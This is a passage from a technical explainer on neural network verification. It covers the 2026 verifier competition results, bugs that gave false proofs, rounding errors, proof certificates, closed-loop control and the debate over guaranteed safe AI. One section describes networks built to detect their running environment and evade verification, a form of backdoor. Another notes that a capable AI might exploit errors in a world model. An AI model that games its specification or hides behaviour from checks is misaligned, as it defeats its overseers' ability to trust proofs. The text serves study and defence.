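| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came close behind. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it combines most of the methods described above. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal program that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It solved 46% of the instances, so nearly half could be settled without branch and bound.

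The 94% depends on the choice of benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN might not verify the same share of the networks an engineer brings to it. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, which both leading tools solved completely. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%. The tool's team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, though a benchmark entered the main track only if at least half the participants voted for it. But some proposers made their benchmarks harder than a random selection by removing the instances that simple methods could prove.

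### Which networks remain hard

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. These are the results for α,β-CROWN on several of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Number of inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
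| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 1.8 million | up to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The two best tools solved all 80 instances for the drone controller, which has 275 parameters, but the third-best solved only nine. The controller's properties cover wide regions of the drone's possible states, so many of its neurons can switch on or off. VGG16 has half a million times as many parameters, but its properties concern small changes to one photograph, some of them to a single pixel, and these changes leave many neurons stable.

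The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is built. ReluSplitter, a tool for making test problems, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the output for any input. The same properties hold, but they are harder to prove. SuperSimple solved 43% of the benchmark that includes these rewritten networks, while the two leading tools solved all of it.

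Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, usually by rewarding tight bounds during training, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way, which they present as the current state of the art. One was right on 83.5% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier was right and would stay right if no colour value changed by more than 2 steps on the 256-step scale. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2% of ordinary images and provably robust to such changes on 35.5%.

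Wider networks didn't reliably help. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2 steps, a wider version was slightly more accurate, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60.3%. For 14.3% of images, the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. Some of those images may well have been robust, so the effect of widening the network on robustness is uncertain.

Activation functions other than ReLU can also make verification difficult. The traffic-sign classifiers reduce values to +1 or −1, so a neuron's output jumps when its input crosses zero. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property of these networks. When a proof is missing, the property could be false or the bounds could be too weak, and the results don't show which.

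Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify than other networks of the same size. Their attention layers calculate how strongly each part of the input should influence the others, then multiply those strengths by other quantities that also depend on the input. Straight lines approximate such products poorly. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The task was to prove that changing each colour value by at most one step leaves the answer the same. The designers removed easy instances and those with known counterexamples, which left 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these (61.5%). A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but nothing in the results confirms the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

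The kinds of property also remain limited. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most specifications describe small regions around known examples, because nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, all realistic photographs. The competition's standard format, VNN-LIB, could not express a property that compares two networks, or two runs of the same network, until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

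### How far verification is from language models

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, is slightly bigger than the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That version has 124 million parameters. Verifiers still can't handle the whole of GPT-2 in the same way. Ladner and Althoff wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* in September 2026 that the tools "do not scale yet to the full model", and verified it one layer at a time.

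Ladner and Althoff studied the simplified stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's internal calculations. They wanted to prove that, for a given sentence, a stand-in stays close to the real layer even if someone replaces words with synonyms. They ran altered sentences through the model and built a set around the values that reached each layer. A proof for the sixth layer therefore holds for every point in the set built there, but nobody has proved that this set contains everything the first five layers could produce. Ideally, the verifier would start with a set containing all the altered versions of the sentence and pass it through every layer.

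The guarantees of closeness weakened in later layers. The largest differences found by deliberate attacks also grew, so weak bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in mind cut its proven maximum error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive the changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

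*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for certifying that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the input changes slightly. The method covers all 12 of the model's blocks and certified 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. But it relies on a safety factor that the researchers adjusted by experiment. When they raised it from 1.5 to 2, the false certificates disappeared from their tests and the certified share fell from 54% to 40%. A factor chosen this way can fail on an input outside the experiment, so these certificates are closer to well-tested estimates than to proofs.

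Other researchers are working on larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), by developers of NeuralSAT, which aims to develop zonotope methods for large GPT models. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers that are still difficult for the competition's tools.

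Verifying a language model is hard for reasons besides scale. A proof that the next token stays the same covers only one step, but an answer may take hundreds of steps, each with the earlier tokens as part of its input. If the first token can change, the verifier has to follow every possible continuation. The engineers would also need a function h that is positive exactly when the finished answer is acceptable, and nobody can write down such a function for most uses of a language model.

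## When a verifier gives a wrong answer

A verifier is a program, and programs have bugs. To rely on a proof from one, an engineer has to accept three separate claims:

- The algorithm is sound on paper.
- The program carries out the algorithm correctly.
- The proof covers the network as it actually runs, on a particular processor with a particular software library.

A verifier's algorithm can be unsound. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds because its search found no violation. Developers can also make a mistake when they code a sound algorithm. Even a program without bugs may only prove something about the network as a mathematical formula with exact numbers, while the network running on the engineer's computer rounds its sums and gives a different answer.

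### Bugs that other tools could not expose

Marabou, a later verifier from the developers of Reluplex, reported proofs for 100% of the vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition. Nobody had a counterexample to any of the properties, so no other tool contradicted the results. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

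The competition had relied on differential testing, which compares the tools' answers. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a counterexample, running the network on the counterexample shows which tool is wrong. But if one tool reports a proof and all the others run out of time, the proof can't be compared with another answer. The extra proofs that ACT reported on this benchmark in 2026 raise the same problem, though nobody has shown that they are wrong.

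Zhou and colleagues solved the problem by building networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves. They worked as follows:

1. They chose a random input and gave it one of two labels. The inputs were small, with between 10 and 75 numbers from −1 to 1.
2. They chose a second point to become the counterexample. The property allowed each number to change by up to 0.2 (or 0.5 in some networks), and they moved every number by at least 98% of that limit, so the point lay near a corner of the allowed region.
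3. They trained a network to give the wrong label at the planted point and the right label everywhere else in the region.
4. They attacked the finished network and discarded the cases in which an attack found a counterexample.

The training in step 3 had two goals. At the planted point c, the network received the penalty

max(0, right(c) − wrong(c) + 0.01),

where right(c) and wrong(c) are its scores for the two labels. The penalty disappears once the wrong label leads by 0.01. Zhou and colleagues kept the lead this small because a larger one made the point easier for attacks to find. The other goal was robustness. After each round of training, an attack program searched the region for inputs that the network got wrong, and the network trained on those too. Correcting the network at a new point often broke it at earlier ones, so each round used the results of the last 300 attacks.

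The final attacks were much stronger, with 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each, plus a standard collection of other methods. They still missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. On two networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted points to the nearest input with the right answer, which averaged 0.00026 on one and 0.00073 on the other. The faults resemble the spike in the three-neuron network but are far narrower and lie in a space with many more dimensions.

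A tool that reports a proof for any of these 206 properties has given a false pass. The benchmark also includes properties without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave false passes: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks, both of which used average pooling. An average pooling layer slides a window over an image and outputs the average at each position. The width of the window and the length of its steps are separate settings. A window three numbers wide produces two averages from a row of six numbers if it moves three places at a time, and four if it moves one place at a time. Both verifiers used the auto_LiRPA library, which calculated bounds as if the step always equalled the width. When the two differed, the library produced wrong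 bounds without warning.

The method of calculating bounds was sound, but the code that implemented it had a bug. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT might never have exposed the bug, because both use the same library and could make the same mistake. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that it had proved 19 of the 20 planted properties on vision transformers, and all ten on another network. Its developers suspect that its connection to the optimisation program Gurobi is at fault, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, although neither could handle the transformers.

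SoundnessBench can expose bugs in a verifier but can't show that it has none. Its networks are small and use only a few kinds of layer. Many of the clean results are also uninformative, because a verifier that runs out of time on a property with a planted counterexample avoids wrongly passing it without showing that its proofs are sound.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included 60 properties from a new version of SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues published a count, for the whole main track, of answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample:

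| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Instances solved | Where most of the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | Small text classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | Small text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | Small text classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | Classifiers of distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
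| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Agate's total is weak evidence about verifiers in general. Agate is an early prototype by one unaffiliated developer, David Shriver, who reports that a last-minute bug damaged the counterexamples it wrote out. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received 17 penalties on a benchmark with 17 false properties and 12 on another with 12. It had probably reached the right verdict in those cases and then supplied broken evidence. Shriver has since fixed the bug.

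The counts combine two very different kinds of error. A false proof could lead an engineer to install an unsafe network, whereas a counterexample that fails when someone runs it only wastes time. The published totals don't separate the two, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors may not all be false proofs. NeuralSAT still scored zero on the text-classifier benchmark because of the penalties, even though it solved 89% of the instances.

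The counts also leave out false proofs that nobody refuted, because a proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If all of Marabou's proofs from 2023 had appeared in 2026, the table would not have included them. Some benchmarks avoid this problem because they are built so that the correct answers are known. The logic-puzzle networks, for example, come from 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without.

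### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, which came second, is not in the table. An AI wrote most of its code, so few people may have read the code closely, but Vibecheck has no known errors on the instances it solved.

Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples can be trusted whoever wrote the program, because the organisers ran each network on the proposed input and saw the violation. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. A verifier can only give a false proof when the property is false, and Vibecheck found counterexamples to most of the false properties itself. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 22 properties that Vibecheck left unsettled. Vibecheck correctly reported no proof of these, but 22 is a small number of tests. Even if they were a random sample of false properties, Vibecheck could still wrongly prove up to about 13% of such properties (95% upper limit). Fourteen of the 22 also concerned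 the traffic-sign classifiers, for which no tool proved anything.

Most of Vibecheck's proofs agree with α,β-CROWN's, which is some reassurance, but the two tools use many of the same methods and could share a mistake. The same doubts apply to verifiers written by people, and SoundnessBench found false proofs in three of those. There is therefore a strong case for checking each proof separately, whoever wrote the verifier.

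### Rounding errors in the running network

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only every second whole number. It has no way to store 2⁵³ + 1, and rounds it down to 2⁵³ under the usual rules. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

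The result also depends on the number format. In single precision, which has 24 binary digits, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

A neuron may add thousands of products, and graphics processors split such sums among many small units. The order of addition can depend on the hardware and the software library, and can change from one run to the next. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time.

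Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network with exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Careful verifiers use interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If such a verifier calculates the sum above as (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, it gets an interval that contains only 1. This is the exact answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But a computer that calculates the sum as (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

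If the verifier had used the other order too, it would have put 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2, which includes both answers. The verifier must therefore use the same order of operations as the running network, or allow for every order that could occur. Exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it only confirms that the exact answer is 1.

Szász and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They built networks that behave well as mathematical formulas but change their behaviour in a particular environment, which the networks detect from the order or precision of their own calculations. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks correctly. An engineer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't assume that the proof covers the installed copy.

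A verifier can be wrong even about a network that isn't malicious. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two ordinary image classifiers and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier could only just prove local robustness, then searched for small changes that made the running network misclassify them. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, it misclassified an image that the verifier had ruled out as a counterexample.

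The failure rate varied widely between implementations. On colour photographs, one method for graphics processors failed in 25 of 32 cases, while another for the same processors failed in six. The first method gains speed by rearranging the arithmetic, which also makes its rounding errors larger.

These rates don't apply to typical proofs, because Jia and Rinard chose images on which the right label was barely ahead. Their search succeeded in all 35 cases where the remaining lead on the running network was less than about one millionth, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.0003. A network whose right label leads by a wide margin throughout the region is much safer from rounding errors, as long as nobody designed it to amplify them.

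Verifiers with loose bounds have an accidental safety margin. CROWN, an early bound-propagation method, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the versions that were barely robust. Jia and Rinard could still make it give a wrong answer with a specially built network. They also warn against verifying a slightly larger region than necessary as a precaution, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the extra margin may be smaller than the error.

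### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose the inputs may go up to 1 and the network fails only at 1.00001. A verifier that reports a proof is right, but a counterexample at 1.00001 would also have passed the check.

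The 2026 rules apply no tolerance to the input. The organisers run the network on the proposed input with one fixed version of a standard program, on an ordinary processor, and compare the result with the property:

| Result of the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Effect on a tool that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The output violates the property exactly | Full | Penalty |
| The output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full | None |
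| The input is not allowed, or the output misses by more | Penalty | None |

Suppose "dog" must always have the highest score, and one tool reports a counterexample while another reports a proof. If "cat" leads by 0.00005 in the reference run, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points. If "dog" leads by 0.00005, both tools get full points, although their answers contradict each other. The organisers allow this because rounding alone can make a real counterexample narrowly fail in the reference run.

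Borderline cases remain because the reference run also rounds. Another version of the program, or another processor, might instead put "cat" ahead. Fixing the version makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions still depend on the implementation.

### Proof certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it can support that answer with a proof certificate, which records enough of its reasoning for a small, separate program to confirm the result.

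For networks with ReLU neurons, the main tool is a result about linear constraints called the Farkas lemma. Suppose a counterexample x would have to satisfy a set of constraints, written together as Ax ≤ b. The lemma states that no such x exists exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 for which

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Someone can multiply the constraints by non-negative numbers and add the results so that all the variables cancel, leaving an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5.

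The two-neuron network from the previous section gives a complete example. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the property is that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 2.5. When both neurons are on, y equals 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, or −2x₁ ≤ −2.5. It would also need x₁ ≤ 1. Adding twice the second constraint to the first gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so there is no counterexample in this case. The certificate for the whole property lists multipliers for the three cases in the earlier proof:

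| Case | Constraints and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 × (−y ≤ −2.5), 1 × (y − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 1), 0.5 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 0.5 × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 × (−x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.5), 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 × (−2x₁ ≤ −2.5), 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that each constraint follows from the network or the property, and that the sums are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or why it split the problem there. If a bug in the verifier produces a wrong multiplier, the sum no longer gives a contradiction and the checker rejects the certificate, so the result is "unknown" instead of a false pass.

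Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and the developers of NeuralSAT have since published their own method. The checker could have bugs too, but it is much shorter than a verifier and does no searching, so it is easier to prove correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the checker is sound. The checker uses exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding errors.

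Developers can try to prove a verifier correct, one component at a time. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides a problem into pieces. This is a sensible place to start, because the verifier could miss a counterexample that falls in a gap between the pieces. But a proof of one component leaves the rest of the program unproved, and developers may have to redo the proof when they change the code.

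The main drawback of certificates is their size. Every case needs its own multipliers, and branch and bound can produce an enormous number of cases. A verifier also records many unnecessary facts. Isac and colleagues remove these facts in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a method for producing proof certificates works only with the verifier it was built for, so it can't be used to test the many others. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

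### What a certificate leaves open

To accept a result that has a certificate, an engineer has to trust only the checker and the rules it applies, not the verifier's code. The verifier's search algorithm doesn't even have to be sound, because multipliers that pass the check prove the result even if they were found by a lucky guess. The certificate covers only that result, so other results from the same verifier need their own.

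The checker must also work out the network's constraints from the original network file. If it took its description of the pooling layer from a verifier with the average-pooling bug, the arithmetic in the certificate would be correct and the checker would accept a false proof.

The constraints in a certificate of this kind describe exact sums, so the certificate does not show that the property holds for the running network, which rounds its results. It would be just as valid if the installed copy computed 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 instead of 1. To cover the installed copy, the constraints would have to allow for its rounding, which requires knowing how it carries out each operation.

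Engineers could also change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to evenly spaced values. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01, for example, and rounding errors never exceed 0.001, then a computed sum of 0.4203 means the exact sum is 0.42. Rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. The running network then agrees with the mathematical one, but there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than on ordinary ones.

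Another option is to verify the code that runs the network instead of the formula. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that automated tools for checking ordinary software can already account for rounding and other low-level details. These tools have to follow each operation in the program, which makes a problem that is already hard with exact numbers even harder.

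Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. A proof about a file of weights would then also specify the processor, number format and software library, and an engineer who changed any of these would need to verify the new version.

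## From a proved network to a safe system

Engineers who install a verified network usually want to conclude that the whole system is safe. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The property rules out the harm that matters.
2. The model of the system's surroundings is accurate.
3. The network has the property.

A proof supports only the third premise, even when it has no rounding or program errors.

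### A car in a crosswind

*Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car on a windy road. The edges of the road are 3 units from its centre. At each time step, a network receives the latest sensor reading of the car's position, x, and the previous reading, y. It outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(x, y). Daggitt and colleagues assume that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

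The verifier's task is to prove that

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25.

In other words, the network must stay close to the simple rule y − 2x. The rest is algebra. Suppose the car starts at rest in the middle of the road, with no wind. Putting the network's output into the equations for the car's movement cancels most of the terms and leaves

next position = wind change − 2 · (latest sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (network's deviation from the rule).

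The wind contributes at most 1, the two sensor errors at most 0.75 and the network less than 1.25. The total is below 3, so the car stays on the road.

If the wind can change by 1.5 in one step, the total can reach almost 3.5 and the car may leave the road, even though the proof about the network is still correct. A less obvious fault is that the model limits how fast the wind can change but not how strong it can become. It also lets the car's sideways speed grow without limit to match the wind, whereas a real car's tyres would lose their grip.

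Even here, the software rescales the readings before the network receives them, so that −3.25 becomes 0.09375 and 3.25 becomes 0.90625. The verifier checks the rescaled range. If the installed software used a different scale, the proof would cover the wrong readings.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between real things and the numbers that represent them. This gap can also cause a verifier to report false failures. If 0 represents "no" and 1 represents "yes", engineers often have the verifier check every value from 0 to 1 because that is faster. The verifier may then find a counterexample at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to either answer.

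### What a box of sentences contains

The embedding gap is much wider for language. The small text classifiers in VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, come from the safeNLP benchmark. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Kaulen and colleagues motivate the first by citing a European Union legal requirement that chatbots disclose that they aren't human when someone asks.

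A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should be similar for sentences with similar meanings. In safeNLP the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence. The benchmark's designers created each property as follows:

1. They took a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. They made variants of it, using programs that change letters or words and a language model, Vicuna, that rephrases the whole sentence.
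3. They drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.
4. They required the classifier to give every point in the box the same answer, here "asks about robots".

People want the chatbot to recognise the question however a user words it. The proof would show this only if the box contained every sentence with that meaning. If the box also contained sentences with other meanings, the classifier would misjudge them.

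Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how many regions a verifier could prove and how many new sentences those regions contained. They first used tiny boxes extending 0.005 in each direction from a sentence's embedding. The verifier proved 88.7% of the boxes for robot questions and 97.9% of those for medical questions. But the boxes contained only 2% of the new variants they generated of the robot questions, and 10 of the 11,209 variants of the medical ones. Almost all the space the verifier had covered was empty space between sentences. A single large box around the robot questions contained 51% of the variants, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

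Boxes built from variants, as in safeNLP, worked better. Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifiers to be robust inside these boxes and discarded variants whose embeddings were too far from the original's. The boxes with proofs then contained 71% of the medical variants but only 22% of the robot questions. In an ordinary test, the same robot classifier recognised about 94% of altered questions, so most of its correct answers had no proof. These figures may overstate how well the classifiers work for real users, because the same kinds of program produced both the boxes and the variants used to evaluate them.

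Casadio and colleagues found three boxes containing a sentence that didn't belong, all for robot questions, and give the rate as 0.09% of 3,400 boxes. Only about 744 of those boxes had a proof, so the rate among proved boxes is 0.4%. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". The proof guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a question about robots. There may be more such sentences, since the search covered only variants of sentences in the datasets. Nobody can list every sentence in a box, because there is no general way to turn a point back into a sentence.

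Some boxes were also built partly from faulty sentences. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. Two annotators each checked 50 of its rewritten robot questions. One judged that 20% no longer belonged in the category, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which ones, so the boundary of the category is unclear too. Faulty sentences create a specification gap, a difference between the property being verified and what people want from the system. A verifier can't detect this gap, because the faulty sentences help define the property.

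The harm from a misplaced sentence depends on how engineers use the classifier. Casadio and colleagues propose placing it in front of a large language model, so that questions about robots or medicine go to a system with fixed rules. A user who types "You a chump" would then get an unnecessary reminder that the chatbot is a machine. If a box instead marked sentences as harmless, a dangerous request inside it would get through every time.

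### Closed-loop verification

In the crosswind example, simple algebra connected the network's output to the movement of the car. For most physical systems, this step requires a program. Closed-loop verification covers a network together with the system it steers, including the effect of each output on the network's next input. The engineer supplies equations for the physical system and a set of starting states. The program then calculates a set that contains every output the network could give from those states, and another that contains every state the system could reach before the next output. It repeats both calculations from this new set of states.

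The enclosures can grow quickly. Suppose a controller halves a position x at every step by subtracting 0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats x and 0.5x as unrelated, so after one step it gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps it allows positions up to about 58, when the true maximum is about 0.001. Practical tools slow this growth by using zonotopes and similar shapes, or by splitting the starting set.

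Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of an annual competition for this kind of verification. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, tried 12 problems. The organisers don't rank the tools. At least one tool settled ten of the problems by proof or counterexample, although the tools simplified some of them. These are some of the results:

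| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| A drone with four rotors reaches a set height and stays there | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| An airplane keeps its position and angles within limits | Three tools found violations |
| A spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | No full proof; JuliaReach succeeded with half the range of starting velocities |
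| A moving cart balances a pole | No full proof; CORA succeeded with each starting range cut to 40% |

For the pole, reducing each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. The braking proof is also narrow, covering five seconds of one manoeuvre with starting speeds that vary by less than 1%.

Two other problems show how much can depend on the second premise. In one, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft keep the required vertical distance of 100 feet if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. Both tools found a violation with the same networks if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest.

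The other problem is a pendulum whose controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the pendulum enters a safe range of angles within half a second and stays there for the next half second. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and it found a violation. The results concern different systems, so they don't contradict each other. An engineer would have to know how the real controller behaves to decide which result applies.

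The physics is often simplified too. In the airplane model, for example, mass and gravity both equal 1, and there are no separate equations for the effects of the air. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

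In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build far more powerful AI systems around an argument of this kind. A world model would describe mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification would state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would prove that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

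Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They consider it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical. They argue that above a certain level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They also argue that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with AI without them. Their case is stronger because random tests provide little protection against attackers or against disasters too rare to appear in a sample.

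Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that nobody can model the world well enough. The closed-loop results partly support this objection. At most 12 numbers describe the physical system in any of the competition's problems, yet two of those problems still have no full proof. Showing that a general-purpose AI will never help someone make a biological weapon would require a world model that covers biology, laboratories and the people who might misuse the AI's answers. The specification would have to separate dangerous help from ordinary teaching, which is harder than recognising a question about robots. A capable AI could also make errors in the world model more dangerous. If it searches for the plan that scores best in the model, it may choose one that works only because the model is wrong, such as a plan that relies on the car's unlimited sideways speed.

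One answer to the critics is that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, as the crosswind model includes every wind change up to 1, and doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. But each added possibility makes the proof harder. If the wind could change by 2.25 per step, the wind and sensor errors together would use up the full 3 units, and the network would have to follow the rule y − 2x exactly. With larger changes, the proof would fail for every network.

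Developers could also restrict what the AI can do. An AI that only adjusts the valves in a chemical plant needs a model of the plant, not of the world. Engineers already have good equations for many such systems, and they can measure whether the equations' assumptions hold and switch to a simpler controller if they don't. This is the most convincing version of the proposal, but it leaves out the general-purpose systems that cause much of the concern, because a company can't restrict them in this way without changing what it sells.

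Progress in automated proof would make the proposal more practical but would not settle the dispute. A better prover could handle larger networks and more detailed world models, and AI could help write the models, but someone would still have to measure the wind. If engineers are 95% confident that the wind will stay within the limit on a particular journey, a flawless proof justifies 95% confidence that the car will stay on the road, provided the rest of the model is right.

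## Flawed benchmarks for general-purpose models

Nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose language model, so developers judge these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A score can mislead even if the testers use many tasks and calculate the error bars correctly, because the tasks may not measure the ability people care about.

### Validity and reliability

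Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A reliable test can still lack validity, because it may consistently measure something other than what people take it to measure. Suppose the longest option is correct for 90% of the questions in a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. A model that always picks the longest option would score about 90% on every run. Adding thousands of similar questions would shrink the error bars, but the score still wouldn't measure the model's medical knowledge.

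A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the abstract ability it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or coding skill, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for language models, reports widespread gaps that undermine their construct validity. These gaps are hard to see in the scores, so someone has to read the tasks to find them, as engineers did for two of the most widely used coding benchmarks.

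### How hidden tests grade a code change

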